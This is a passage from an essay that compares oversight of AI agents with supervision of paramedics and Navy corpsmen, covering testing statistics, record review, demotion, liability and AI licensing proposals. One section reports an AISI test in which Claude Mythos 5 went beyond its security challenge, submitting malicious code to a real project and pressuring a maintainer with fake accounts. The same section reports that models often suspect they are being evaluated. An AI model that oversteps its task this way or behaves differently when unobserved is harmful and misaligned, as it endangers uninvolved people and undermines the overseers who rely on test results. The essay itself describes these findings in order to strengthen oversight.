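The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 cases a month would make about 120 serious errors. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of error-free cases. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

Most promotion rules, including the thresholds in Utah's prescribing trials, have to tolerate some disagreement between the system and its reviewers. Consider a rule that promotes an agent if reviewers disagree with it in at most 4 of 250 cases, or 1.6%. The chance of passing depends on how often the agent would agree with them in the long run:

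| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 13% |
| 98% | 44% |
| 99% | 89% |

An agent with 97% agreement would average 7.5 disagreements per batch, nearly twice the limit, but would pass about one time in eight. An agent with 99% agreement would fail about one time in nine. A larger batch with the same percentage limit would distinguish the two agents more reliably.

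Retakes weaken the test. If the 97% agent can try again with a new batch after each failure, it has about a one in three chance of passing within three attempts and an even chance within five. Testing many skills at once creates the same problem. If a company tests 40 skills at 97%, about five will pass by luck. The rule should limit the number of attempts or count earlier failures along with the latest batch.

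The calculations also assume that the reviewed cases resemble future ones. If one patient in a hundred has a rare kidney condition, there is an 8% chance that a batch of 250 includes no such patients. An AI prescriber that gives every patient with the condition the wrong dose could then pass without an error. Testers should add rare and dangerous cases and score them separately, so that the ordinary cases don't hide the failures.

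A physician may approve a medic after watching far fewer than 250 procedures, partly because a person who handles ordinary cases well will often notice an unusual one and ask for help. An agent might not, so a company needs more evidence before approving it. However, the company can test the agent on thousands of old cases in a day without letting it act on them, and no medic could work through that many.

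### When the model or the work changes

An AI model does not forget skills through lack of practice, because its parameters stay the same until someone changes them. But a test result can go out of date when the work changes. In Weber and Taneja's pilot, the new topic reduced the score for giving a clear and realistic next step to 0.770, even though the advice still matched the professional's method and style. A fixed schedule for retesting is therefore not enough, and the company should also retest the agent after adding a tool, entering a new market or seeing the mix of requests change.

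Replacing the model is a bigger change. A paramedic who changes employers keeps the same skills, but an updated model may have lost an ability or gained one that nobody has tested. In terms of the paramedic's four sets, the law and company policy (L) stay the same, but the operator no longer knows what the agent can do (E) or has done reliably in tests (C). The local approval (K) should lapse because it was for the previous version.

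The Digital Apprentice offers a partial answer. It stores people's corrections and uses them to guide the agent immediately, without changing the model. Once it has enough corrections, it can train an updated model on them, and it rejects the update if quality scores fall. The operator can trace each update to particular corrections or observed human decisions. A company that rents a model from an AI developer cannot trace the developer's updates this way, because it doesn't know everything that changed.

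Fully requalifying an updated model could be slow. Under the Digital Apprentice's rule, a promotion needs four batches, because the latest batch is compared with the one three batches earlier. With 250 cases in a batch, the model would need 1,000 reviewed cases for each skill. A company with 1,000 suitable cases a day could do this in a day, but one with 20 would take 50 days. If new versions came out every month, the smaller company's agent would never finish qualifying.

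The company can reduce the delay by keeping the approved version in use while the new one processes the same cases without acting on them. Reviewers then concentrate on the cases where the two versions differ. They should still check some where the versions agree, because both may make the same mistake. If the new version passes, it can start with the actions that are easiest to reverse. The company should also make sure the developer cannot replace the model without notice.

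### When the agent suspects a test

An exam is useful evidence only if the agent behaves similarly at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be under evaluation.

This does not mean that suspicion changed the model's behavior, but it leaves almost no cases for comparison. If the same percentage held in an exam of 250 cases, the model would consider that it might be being tested in all but about 10. Ten cases without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to 26%, so the exam would provide little evidence about how the model behaves when that thought doesn't occur to it. Ordinary office work may raise less suspicion than AISI's scenarios, which were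 designed to detect misbehavior.

Anthropic has its own evidence of test awareness from inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the company's published results. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis connected an internal sign of test awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without one, an operator cannot tell whether to adjust a test score up or down.

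Medics also know when they are taking an exam, but an exam can still show what they are able to do. A medic who places a breathing tube correctly in front of a board has demonstrated the skill. The board will find it much harder to test whether he keeps honest drug records when nobody is watching. Tests of agents have the same limitation. If an agent repairs a database correctly during a test, that is good evidence of its ability, but if it leaves private files alone during a test, that is weaker evidence that it will do so at work.

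Asking the agent what it should do is also not enough. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a security challenge in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the challenge that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm.

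AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. AISI also reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real person with no part in the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

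A written exam on the rules would have missed this problem, since the model could often give the right answer. A written exam is more informative for a medic, because a medic who knows that a drug is dangerous for a patient will rarely give it. Examiners should put an agent in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish the task, and record what it does. Questions about the rules are still useful for finding gaps in the agent's knowledge.

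The simulations also showed that a model can behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. A deployed agent could do serious damage if it wrongly decided that a customer was fictional.

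Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the newer models may be better at recognizing this kind of test. An operator should not promote an updated model based on such a result alone.

Real work under supervision provides better evidence. The agent deals with real customers and files while a person approves each action, and the company can record every request the person refuses. But the agent may behave better because someone will check its actions. Its first unsupervised actions should therefore be ones the company can reverse, and someone should review them before the company allows anything riskier.

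## Reviewing the work and taking permissions back

When a medic treats patients alone, the supervising provider learns how it went mainly by reading the medic's records afterward. The provider may check every case (*later review*) or a random sample (*sampled review*). Because these patients have already been treated, the review mainly protects future patients, and only if someone acts on the findings.

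### The Navy's independent duty corpsmen

An independent duty corpsman is an experienced Navy corpsman who diagnoses and treats service members in places without a physician, such as a submarine or a Marine reconnaissance unit. The Department of the Navy's *Independent Duty Corpsman Reporting System Implementation* (2025) bars them from practicing outside a supervision program. Their supervisors must submit quarterly and annual reports through a single system for the whole Navy and Marine Corps. The system also keeps past adverse remarks, which would otherwise be easy to lose when a corpsman changes units. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Fleet Marine Force Operational Medicine Clinical Quality Management and Patient Safety Program* (2026) requires every corpsman in a Marine unit to have a supervising physician, even if the chain of command has no medical officer.

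The Department of the Navy's *Training, Certification, Supervision Program, and Employment of Independent Duty Hospital Corpsmen (IDCs)* (2007) explained how the review worked. The current version, the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 6400.1A* (2019), updated the supervision guidance, so the 2007 figures may have changed.

Under the 2007 rules, the physician read the records of 10% of the corpsman's patient contacts each quarter. The physician checked whether the history and examination were adequate, whether the tests and diagnosis made sense, whether the treatment was right, and whether the corpsman had referred patients who needed it and stayed within his scope of practice. The two then discussed the cases and both signed a record of the discussion. I Marine Expeditionary Force's *Certification, Training, Supervision, and Employment of Independent Duty Corpsman* (2018), an order for a large Marine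 force based in California, required these discussions to be in person and limited each physician to supervising three corpsmen.

A physician could postpone the review if it would endanger a deployed unit's mission, but had to complete it within two months of the unit's return. So a mistake made in the first week of a six-month deployment might go unreviewed for nearly eight months. An agent's records can reach a reviewer within seconds, so a company rarely has a comparable reason to wait.

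### Events that trigger a review

Reviewers read only one record in ten, so the Navy also lists events that need a closer look. The Department of the Navy's *Health Care Quality Assurance Policies for Operating Forces* (2022) lists 21 for medical care, including any death, a medication error, three or more visits for the same unresolved complaint, poor follow-up of an abnormal test result, and an incomplete record. Some of these events are not mistakes, since a patient can die despite excellent care.

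Units screen records for these events after each visit, after each admission to the sick bay, or at random. On long deployments, the Navy wants reviewers to focus on patterns in how a corpsman treats patients, seeks advice and evacuates people. Reviewers might then notice a corpsman who never asks for advice, even if each record looks fine. The Navy also requires a written evaluation of every corpsman's competence each year.

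Marine medical staff must report safety problems, including mistakes caught in time. The most serious events lead to both an analysis of the underlying causes and a separate quality investigation. The U.S. Marine Corps prohibits using safety reports for discipline because the reports are meant to reduce future risk. If a review uncovers a possible crime, the commander can open a separate investigation, but its investigators must gather their own evidence. A physician reviewing the care may not run that investigation at the same time.

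A company should similarly protect employees who report that they approved a harmful request from an agent, because otherwise the company may first hear of such mistakes from its customers.

The Army's best-known regulation on clinical quality is AR 40-68, from 2004. Defense Department rules for the whole military health system now cover many of the same topics, including patient safety and credentialing. They include a department instruction and a patient safety manual, both amended in May 2025. Local regulations add detail. At Fort Jackson (2026), an Army training base in South Carolina, the command surgeon keeps technical supervision of all healthcare operations, and enlisted medics follow the Army's flow charts.

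Civilian ambulance services also commonly combine samples and triggers. The medical director or a quality officer reviews a sample of the crews' reports and every case of certain high-risk types, such as cardiac arrests and intubations. A paramedic's report of an intubation shows only where the paramedic believed the tube was. The reviewer can compare it with the monitor's recording of carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which helps show whether the tube was in the windpipe.

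### What a bad finding leads to

Most findings lead to a conversation. If the problem continues, the response becomes more severe, and more senior people decide on it.

| Response | Navy corpsman under the 2007 rules | Civilian paramedic, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Supervising physician | Medical director or quality officer |
| Retraining | Supervising physician, with a written plan of up to six months | Medical director |
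| Narrowed scope | Supervising physician, by restricting which drugs the corpsman may give | Medical director |
| Suspension | The supervision program's director and manager | Medical director for local approval; the state for the license |
| Permanent loss | The corpsman's command starts the removal of his qualification | The state for the license; the certifying body for the certificate |

Suppose a physician reads 30 records and finds three patients with chest pain whom the corpsman should have referred. Under the 2007 rules, the physician would first discuss the cases with the corpsman, then write a plan to correct the problem. If the corpsman's referrals improved within six months, the matter would end there. If they did not, the program's director and manager could suspend his certification, and he could then see patients only under direct supervision. He could return to independent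 work once he had retrained and the physician had approved his competence in the problem area.

The 2018 Marine order allowed only four months for correction. If patients might be in danger, the program director could suspend a corpsman without waiting for the plan to fail, and the suspension could remove the corpsman from patient care altogether.

The Navy could remove a corpsman's qualification only after training, counseling and guidance had all failed, because the corpsman could never regain it. Either the corpsman or the supervising physician could appeal a suspension to a senior medical authority, such as the Surgeon General of the Navy. A civilian paramedic can usually get a hearing before the state permanently revokes a license, although the state may suspend it first in an emergency. Local rules determine whether and how a paramedic can appeal a medical director's decision.

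The 2007 rules also distinguished poor judgment from lack of practice. Under them, a corpsman who tried and failed to intubate a patient in a life-threatening emergency was not faulted, because that skill depends on repeated experience. The equivalent for an agent is failing at an action that nobody tested it on. When that happens, the company should correct the process that granted the permission as well as the agent.

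### How well record review works

A physician who is required to read records may still miss mistakes. Two physicians reading the same record often disagree about whether the care was poor. In trials across medicine, giving clinicians feedback on their performance has generally improved it, but usually only modestly. The Rangers' registry of treatments may have helped prevent deaths, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the regiment's other changes.

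Records may also lack the facts a reviewer needs. If a record omits allergy information, as many did in the Aachen trial, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether a drug was safe to give.

A company can check how consistent its reviewers are by having two of them review the same records separately and comparing their findings. If the reviewers often disagree, the company should clarify what counts as an error before relying on the error rate.

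### How long a sample takes to find an error

Suppose 1 act in 200 is wrong, and reviewers check a random 10% of acts. The chance that any given act is both wrong and checked is

0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. Reviewers therefore see their first error after 2,000 acts on average. The chance of seeing at least one error in *n* acts is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9995) ≈ 6,000

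A corpsman who sees 100 patients a month would take 20 months to reach 2,000 patients and five years to reach 6,000. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would reach 2,000 actions in one day and 6,000 in three, provided that reviewers could read 200 records a day.

In 2,000 acts there are about 10 errors, and in 6,000 there are about 30. However rare errors are, the number that happen by the time reviewers see one depends on the share of acts they check. The average is 10 if they check 10% of acts and 100 if they check 1%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every error they read. If they recognize only half, all these figures double.

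Ten small mistakes, such as sending ten customers the same email twice, may be tolerable. But suppose an agent wrongly deletes a customer's only copy of a file once in every 50,000 actions. If reviewers check a 10% sample, they would find the first deletion after 500,000 actions, on average, and by then ten customers would have lost their files. The sample might show no problem for months.

Triggers help reviewers find such errors sooner. A program could flag every deletion of a file that has no backup, and every complaint that mentions a missing file. If these triggers caught 80% of wrongful deletions and someone read every flagged case, reviewers would see one after an average of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 wrongful deletions. If even one is unacceptable, the agent needs approval before deleting, because these triggers flag the error only after the file is gone.

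Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases that set off no trigger, because triggers catch only the problems their authors thought of. For example, a corpsman might prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic to a patient who recovers anyway, and the Navy's 21 events might not reveal the mistake. If reviewers check 1,000 unflagged cases and find errors in five, about 0.5% of all unflagged cases contain errors.

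### Logs that a reviewer can use

A medical record lets the physician reconstruct a visit without having been there. An agent's log should let a reviewer do the same.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Corpsman's record | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| The available information | History, examination and test results | The messages, files and tool results the agent received |
| The action | Drugs and procedures | The exact request and the tool's response |
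| The authority for it | The supervising physician's written authorization | The rule that allowed the action, its version and the name of anyone who approved it |
| Who or what acted | The corpsman's signature | The model version and the particular copy |
| The result | Follow-up visits | Later corrections, complaints and reversals |

The surrounding program should write the log, because an agent may describe its own actions incorrectly. The agent's explanation can help a reviewer find the cause of a mistake, but it should be kept separate from the program's record in the log. The agent should not be able to edit the log. The Navy took a similar precaution in 2007 by forbidding corpsmen to carry their own training records to a new unit, although they could keep a copy.

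A complete log can still be hard to use. An agent might make 60 requests to resolve one customer's problem, and a reviewer who sees only a few at random may not understand what went wrong. Sampling whole cases is better, with a short summary at the top of each and the full requests underneath. A missing entry should trigger a review, as an incomplete medical record does in the Navy.

### Demoting an agent automatically

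Weber and Taneja propose that a program keep a running count of how often people correct an agent and demote the agent when the count is too high. To regain a skill, the agent would have to meet the promotion conditions again and get a person's authorization.

The correction rate that triggers demotion should be well above the highest rate allowed for promotion. Suppose a company promotes an agent if people correct no more than 5 of its outputs in a batch of 100, and the agent's true correction rate is 4%. If 6 corrections were enough to demote it, the agent would lose the permission by chance about once every five batches. If demotion took 11 corrections, this would happen about once in 450 batches. An agent whose correction rate had risen to 15% would still reach that higher limit in nine batches out of ten.

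The count is suitable for minor mistakes, but the program should withdraw the permission after a single severe error, such as sending one customer's medical file to another.

Corrections can also increase when the agent has not changed. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy:

- The professional whose methods the agent follows has started working differently. The agent needs new examples.
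- The agent has become worse. The company should return to an earlier version and review its work more often.
- The standard for judging the work has changed. The company should revise its scoring and recalculate the old scores for comparison.

The company may not know the cause at first, but it can demote the agent while it investigates. A suspension can damage a corpsman's career, which is a good reason to allow an appeal. An agent has no career, so a company can demote it on suspicion alone. The employees who rely on the agent should still be able to challenge the decision, since they will have to do its work in the meantime.

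### When every copy makes the same mistake

A medic who misreads a dosing table endangers only the patients he treats, and his supervisor can retrain him while the other medics keep working. If an agent misreads the table, every copy with the same model and instructions may misread it too. Restricting only the copy whose mistake was found would leave the others able to repeat it. The closest medical comparison is a standing order with the wrong dose, which a medical director would withdraw from every crew at once.

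Suppose an online shop runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy changes 20 delivery addresses a day. A reviewer notices that one copy left out an apartment number. The company could respond as follows:

1. Hold address changes by every copy for approval.
2. Give the same case to several other copies without letting them act. If they also leave out the number, the cause is probably the model, the instructions or a tool they share. If they don't, it may be something in the first copy's own data, or chance, because a model can respond differently to the same input.
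3. Search the logs of every copy for earlier addresses with apartment numbers, and correct any that are wrong.
4. Fix the cause, test the agent again and restore the permission to a few copies before the rest.

Holding every address change for approval would take about 667 hours of work a day (20,000 approvals at two minutes each), or 83 people on eight-hour shifts. Once the tests have confirmed the cause, the company could hold only addresses with apartment numbers and allow the others. It should plan for such a hold before promoting the agent, because afterward it may no longer employ enough people to take over the work.

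Running many copies does make shared errors faster to find. If 1 in 200 of the shop's address changes were wrong, a 10% sample would include about 10 errors on the first day. But the average error rate can hide a group of customers for whom the agent is nearly always wrong, such as those with apartment numbers, so reviewers should sort errors by type of case as well as count them. They also shouldn't rely on another copy of the same agent to check the work, since it may miss the same errors.

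To withdraw a permission from every copy of an agent at once, the surrounding program needs to check a central list each time a copy makes a request. If each copy kept its own list, some might still use an old one. When the program cannot reach the central list, it should hold the action unless the order names a different default for an emergency.

The withdrawal also has to cover requests already waiting to run and any other agents the agent has started. If the agent could have copied a password or access key, an engineer should cancel that too, because someone could use it without going through the program. The company can test this by withdrawing a harmless permission on an ordinary day and timing how long the last copy takes to stop using it.

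## Who is responsible when a delegated act causes harm

Withdrawing an agent's permission protects future customers, but someone may still have to compensate those it has already harmed, and someone may deserve punishment. In medicine, the party that pays compensation is often not the one punished, because the person who gives a treatment, the physician who signed the order, the employer and the state each have their own duties.

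### Working "under the doctor's license"

Paramedics need a physician's authorization for many treatments, but they hold their own licenses or certificates. Paramedics, medics and nurses sometimes say that they work "under the doctor's license," which is only partly right because a physician cannot lend a license to anyone. The state can revoke a paramedic's license or certificate for the paramedic's own mistakes. It can also discipline the physician for the physician's own failures, such as approving an untrained crew member or never reviewing the records.

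Suppose a paramedic gives a child ten times the correct dose of a painkiller. Responsibility depends on the cause:

| Cause of the overdose | Who failed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The paramedic misread the syringe | The paramedic | Retraining or discipline, and a claim against the paramedic and the employer |
| The standing order had a misplaced decimal point | The physician who signed it | A malpractice claim, and possibly discipline by the medical board |
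| The ambulance service switched to a stronger solution without telling crews | The employer | A claim against the service |
| The state renewed a license despite evidence of a forged certificate | The state | Often no claim, because the law protects states from many lawsuits |

Several people can be at fault at once. If the dose printed in a standing order is so large that any competent paramedic would question it, a paramedic who gives it is also at fault.

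*Vicarious liability* means having to pay for someone else's wrongdoing despite doing nothing wrong oneself. Most commonly, an employer is liable for the negligence of employees doing their jobs, a rule lawyers call *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). The child's family could therefore claim against the ambulance service even if the service had trained and equipped the paramedic perfectly.

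An ambulance service's medical director usually does not employ the paramedics, so the director is not automatically liable for their mistakes. A physician who owns a clinic and employs a nurse practitioner is more exposed to liability. *What Is the Medical and Legal Risk of Physicians Supervising Advanced Practice* (2024) advises physicians to examine supervisory duties carefully before agreeing to take them on.

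A supervising physician can also be directly at fault. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) lists the situations that lead to malpractice claims against physicians over other clinicians' work. The physician may have supervised too little, or the other clinician may have exceeded the approved scope, examined the patient inadequately, made a wrong diagnosis or posed as a physician.

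Many states allow claims against ambulance crews and their medical directors only for gross negligence or deliberate harm, so a patient who proves an ordinary error made in good faith may receive no compensation.

### Military medicine

The saying about the doctor's license is even less accurate for U.S. military medics. They don't need a state license for their military duties, and patients generally cannot sue them or their supervising physicians personally. Since 1976, federal law has directed malpractice claims against military medical staff to the U.S. government.

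A soldier's wife can sue the government for malpractice at a military hospital in Texas, but the soldier cannot sue over his own treatment there. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service. Congress created a partial exception in December 2019 that lets service members ask the Defense Department to compensate them for malpractice at its hospitals and clinics. The department decides these claims itself, and no court can review its decisions.

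The exception does not cover care in the field. If a medic harms a soldier on the battlefield, the soldier may receive disability benefits but has no malpractice claim. The medic can still lose the physician's approval or face a court-martial for neglecting his duties. Holding someone accountable for a mistake is therefore separate from compensating the person harmed, and a company needs to arrange for both.

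### The death of Elijah McClain

On 24 August 2019, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Elijah McClain, a 23-year-old Black man who had just bought iced tea at a convenience store. A caller had reported that he looked "sketchy" because he was wearing a ski mask and moving his arms. Three officers struggled with him and forced him to the ground, and one put him in a neck hold that cut off blood to his brain. He briefly lost consciousness, then told the officers he couldn't breathe, and later vomited. The officers called for paramedics.

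Colorado's usual scope of practice for paramedics did not include ketamine, but the state health department had granted Aurora's fire service a waiver to give it for *excited delirium*, a supposed condition of extreme agitation and unusual strength. The protocol set the dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram. The paramedics, Jeremy Cooper and his supervisor, Lieutenant Peter Cichuniec, therefore had a license, training and an order that covered the drug. They still had to decide whether McClain had the condition and how much he weighed.

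The officers told the paramedics that McClain was "definitely on something" and had shown incredible strength. The paramedics diagnosed excited delirium from this account and from looking at him. *People v. Cichuniec* (Jones, 2026), an appeals court opinion, notes that their training called for speaking to the patient if possible before making this diagnosis, and for taking his pulse, but they did neither. According to some testimony, he was also calmer by then than during the struggle.

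McClain weighed about 65 kilograms (143 pounds), so the protocol dose was about 325 milligrams. Cooper guessed 100 kilograms, which gives 500 milligrams. Cichuniec guessed 85 kilograms, or 425 milligrams, but thought McClain's agitation justified raising the dose to 500. Witnesses disagreed about whether the protocol allowed that. Cooper injected 500 milligrams, 54% more than the correct dose, and neither paramedic monitored McClain until he was in the ambulance. Cichuniec then noticed that McClain had stopped breathing. Doctors declared him brain dead a few days later.

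A program that checked the dose against the weight would have approved Cooper's request, because he had calculated the dose correctly from the wrong weight.

The coroner's office ruled the cause of death undetermined, and the local district attorney declined to charge anyone. In 2020 the governor ordered the state attorney general to investigate. A pathologist who reviewed the evidence concluded that McClain had died from complications of the ketamine he was given while police and paramedics forcibly restrained him. A grand jury indicted the two paramedics and three police officers, but not the physician who oversaw the paramedics.

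In December 2023 a jury convicted both paramedics of criminally negligent homicide. It also convicted Cichuniec of assault for unlawfully administering a drug. He was sentenced to five years in prison, but a judge reduced the sentence to probation in 2024 (Gruver and Brown, 2026, *Homicide convictions reversed for Colorado paramedics who injected ketamine into Elijah McClain*). The city, as the employer of the police and paramedics, paid McClain's family $15 million to settle a lawsuit.

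On 4 June 2026 the Colorado Court of Appeals reversed both homicide convictions and ordered new trials. The trial judge had told jurors to compare the paramedics with "a reasonable person." When the jurors asked what standard of care that meant, he referred them back to his instructions. In *People v. Cooper*, Jones (2026) held that the right comparison was with a reasonable paramedic treating someone in McClain's condition in Aurora in 2019. A bystander would probably have injected nothing, so jurors using the wrong standard might have convicted Cooper just for giving a drug.

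A jury must judge the paramedics by what their profession accepted when they acted, even though several medical organizations, including the American Medical Association, have since rejected excited delirium as a diagnosis. For the same reason, an agent's log should record which version of its standing order was in force when it acted.

The appeals court upheld Cichuniec's assault conviction. The attorney general has promised to ask the state supreme court to restore the homicide convictions, which could delay new trials (Peipert, Brown and Gruver, 2026, *What to know about new trials ordered for two paramedics*).

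The order did not protect the paramedics because it covered only patients who met its conditions, and the paramedics were responsible for checking that this patient did. Colorado law gives a defense to someone who uses force to treat a patient in an emergency under a physician's direction, but only if the force is reasonable and the person reasonably believes that the treatment will help. Jones upheld the assault conviction, reasoning that the paramedics had departed so far from their training that jurors could infer the paramedics knew ketamine had no medical purpose here.

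Cichuniec also argued that he could not have caused the death because Cooper gave the injection, but the court disagreed. Cichuniec had agreed to the dose and told a crew member to draw it up, and as the senior officer he could apparently have overruled Cooper. An employee who approves an agent's harmful request is in a similar position. The similarity is closer if the employee reads only the agent's summary, because the paramedics likewise relied on the officers' account.

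The defense argued that the two men had followed their training. Many ambulance workers feared that the prosecution would punish honest mistakes. EMS1, a news site for ambulance workers, welcomed the "reasonable provider" standard but warned that it does not excuse bad medicine and that crews can still face criminal charges.

In 2021, Colorado changed its law to forbid police from directing paramedics to give ketamine and to stop accepting excited delirium as a reason for giving it. If a crew cannot weigh the patient, two trained people must now agree on the weight. Cooper's and Cichuniec's guesses were 33 pounds apart, so this rule would have made them reconsider, although both guesses were too high.

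### Treating AI as a supervised clinician

Some researchers want regulators to treat medical AI as a supervised clinician instead of a device. Morrell and colleagues use the precedent of nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and prescribe. Some states let them practice independently, others require a collaborative agreement with a physician, and the strictest require a physician to direct their work.

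Morrell and colleagues propose three matching levels for AI that diagnoses or treats patients without a clinician's input. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would assign each product to a level:

- An independent product could perform its approved functions with no physician involved. This level would suit only the lowest-risk products.
- A collaborative product would work under a written protocol. A physician at the clinic would choose which functions to switch on and how many decisions to review.
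- A supervisory product would need a physician to review every decision before it took effect.

In one proposed example, a product diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under a collaborative protocol, a supervising physician might review every tenth prescription and all prescriptions for children. The physician would have to work in the same specialty and have training in overseeing the product. If the arrangement went wrong, a regulator could cancel the protocol and bar the physician from supervising such products.

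The proposal relies on evidence that nurse practitioners who work independently improve access to care without reducing its quality. That evidence comes from trained people, and the researchers only predict similar benefits from AI. They also note that software can treat many patients at once, which increases the benefit but makes supervision harder. If the ear infection product wrote 1,000 prescriptions a day and each review took two minutes, reviewing one in ten would take over three hours. Reviewing all of them would take about 33 hours, more than four physicians could complete in an eight-hour day.

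Shachar is also an author of a more detailed proposal. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue for licensing AI much as states license clinicians. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, but one language model can help with almost any medical question. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the steps:

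1. The AI passes tests of specific skills, then treats patients under supervision at approved health systems, as a resident would.
2. Its license states which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
3. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow locally and can withdraw them if results are poor.
4. The developer repeats updated tests every year and reports how patients fared.
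5. A licensing board investigates complaints. It can put the AI on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke the license, and it publishes its decisions.

The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions or under a restricted license, and the developer would become liable for functions the AI performed with more autonomy. This seems fair at both ends of the range, because a physician who checks every prescription can catch a bad one, but hospital staff can't catch mistakes in decisions they don't review.

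Responsibility is harder to assign when a physician reviews only some of the decisions. A physician who reviews every tenth decision never sees about nine in ten of the errors. If the hospital were liable only for the decisions its physician had reviewed, it could reduce its liability by reviewing fewer. It would be better to make the hospital liable for failing to do the reviews it had agreed to, and the developer liable for errors that those reviews could not reasonably have caught. Utah has had to settle similar questions in its agreements with companies that offer AI prescribing.

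A bill in Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, would go further and let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Bressman and colleagues think independent practice by AI may still be a stretch.

In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed licensing AI in *JAMA* and proposed a new federal office to run it. An AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the U.S. medical licensing exam, then treat patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its license would last one or two years. Bergman told Penn LDI that the hospital or clinic using the AI should carry "real responsibility" and test it on its own patients, because a vendor's good results may not hold for those patients.

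### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, drafts bills and campaigns for states to adopt them. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license companies to provide medical care through AI. The August version has four autonomy levels:

- L0 is for low-risk systems that need no license but whose owners want one, for example so that insurers can pay for their services.
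- L1 is for systems that advise on critical or urgent conditions.
- L2 is for systems that diagnose or treat under a human clinician who can intervene.
- L3 is for systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without a person supervising each case.

Systems at L2 and L3 could prescribe drugs, but not controlled ones such as ketamine. New licensees would normally spend two years on a provisional license, then receive a full one if their performance matched or exceeded human benchmarks. Similar evidence could move a system from L2 to L3.

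Each company with an L2 or L3 license would need a medical director to oversee its scope, safety protocols, escalation and quality checks. The director would not be liable for the AI's mistakes merely by holding the post. Similarly, an ambulance service's medical director can be liable for a bad protocol but is not automatically liable for every error by a crew. The company would be liable to patients and have to carry insurance.

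The bill's example of suitable insurance is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, although companies would also have to take the number of patients into account. If every copy of an AI made the same dosing error, four successful claims of $1 million would exceed that total. During the provisional period, the bill would also cap what patients could receive for pain and suffering, at an amount chosen by each state, except in cases such as gross negligence. Cicero wants the cap to encourage companies to enter the market, but it would leave some injured patients without full compensation.

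The bill would make it hard for regulators to narrow what AI may do. Two-thirds of a nine-member board would have to approve any general rule that materially restricted AI's scope, so four members could block one. The regulator would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients and would have to choose the least restrictive remedy. Widening the scope would need no such vote, although the regulator could still suspend an individual company's license.

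NHTSA's panel on national ambulance policy expected those who wanted to add an act to the paramedic list to show evidence of a worthwhile benefit. Cicero argues that the shortage of clinicians already harms patients, and that clinicians may oppose new competitors to protect their incomes. Research on nurse practitioners gives some support to the second claim, since some states still restrict them despite evidence that they can work safely alone. However, this research does not show that untested software should be presumed safe.

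A regulator could limit a new system to certain counties or a maximum number of patients, but another clause would exempt consenting patients with a physician's referral who had, for example, a life-threatening or terminal illness. These patients may have the most to gain from faster care, but a mistake could also harm them the most. A medical trainee, by contrast, would normally start with simpler cases.

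### Objections to licensing AI

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) wrote *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with Bressman and colleagues' article. They praise the idea's flexibility but object that it leaves important details unsettled, including the "thorny question" of who would take responsibility for the AI's decisions and pay for its errors. They also doubt whether licensing boards could acquire enough expertise in AI and expect that some central regulation would still be necessary.

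Bressman and colleagues propose who would be liable at each level of autonomy, but their proposal does not bind courts, which have decided few cases about medical AI, as Morrell and colleagues note. A patient can already sue a hospital or a developer, so the essay *The Guessing Machine* goes too far in claiming that when an AI clinician errs there is no human to blame and no chain of liability. It remains unclear which defendant would lose and what the patient would have to prove.

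Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, raises another objection in *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). He argues that AI does not reason like a person and can excel at one test yet fail badly at another, so testers should design exams for AI instead of adapting those for physicians. This is a strong objection to relying on the medical licensing exam, as Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel partly do. Physicians who pass that exam have also spent years with patients, so it does not need to test everything they learned there. In the same article, Bressman acknowledges that many details need work and says that stronger oversight after release may matter most.

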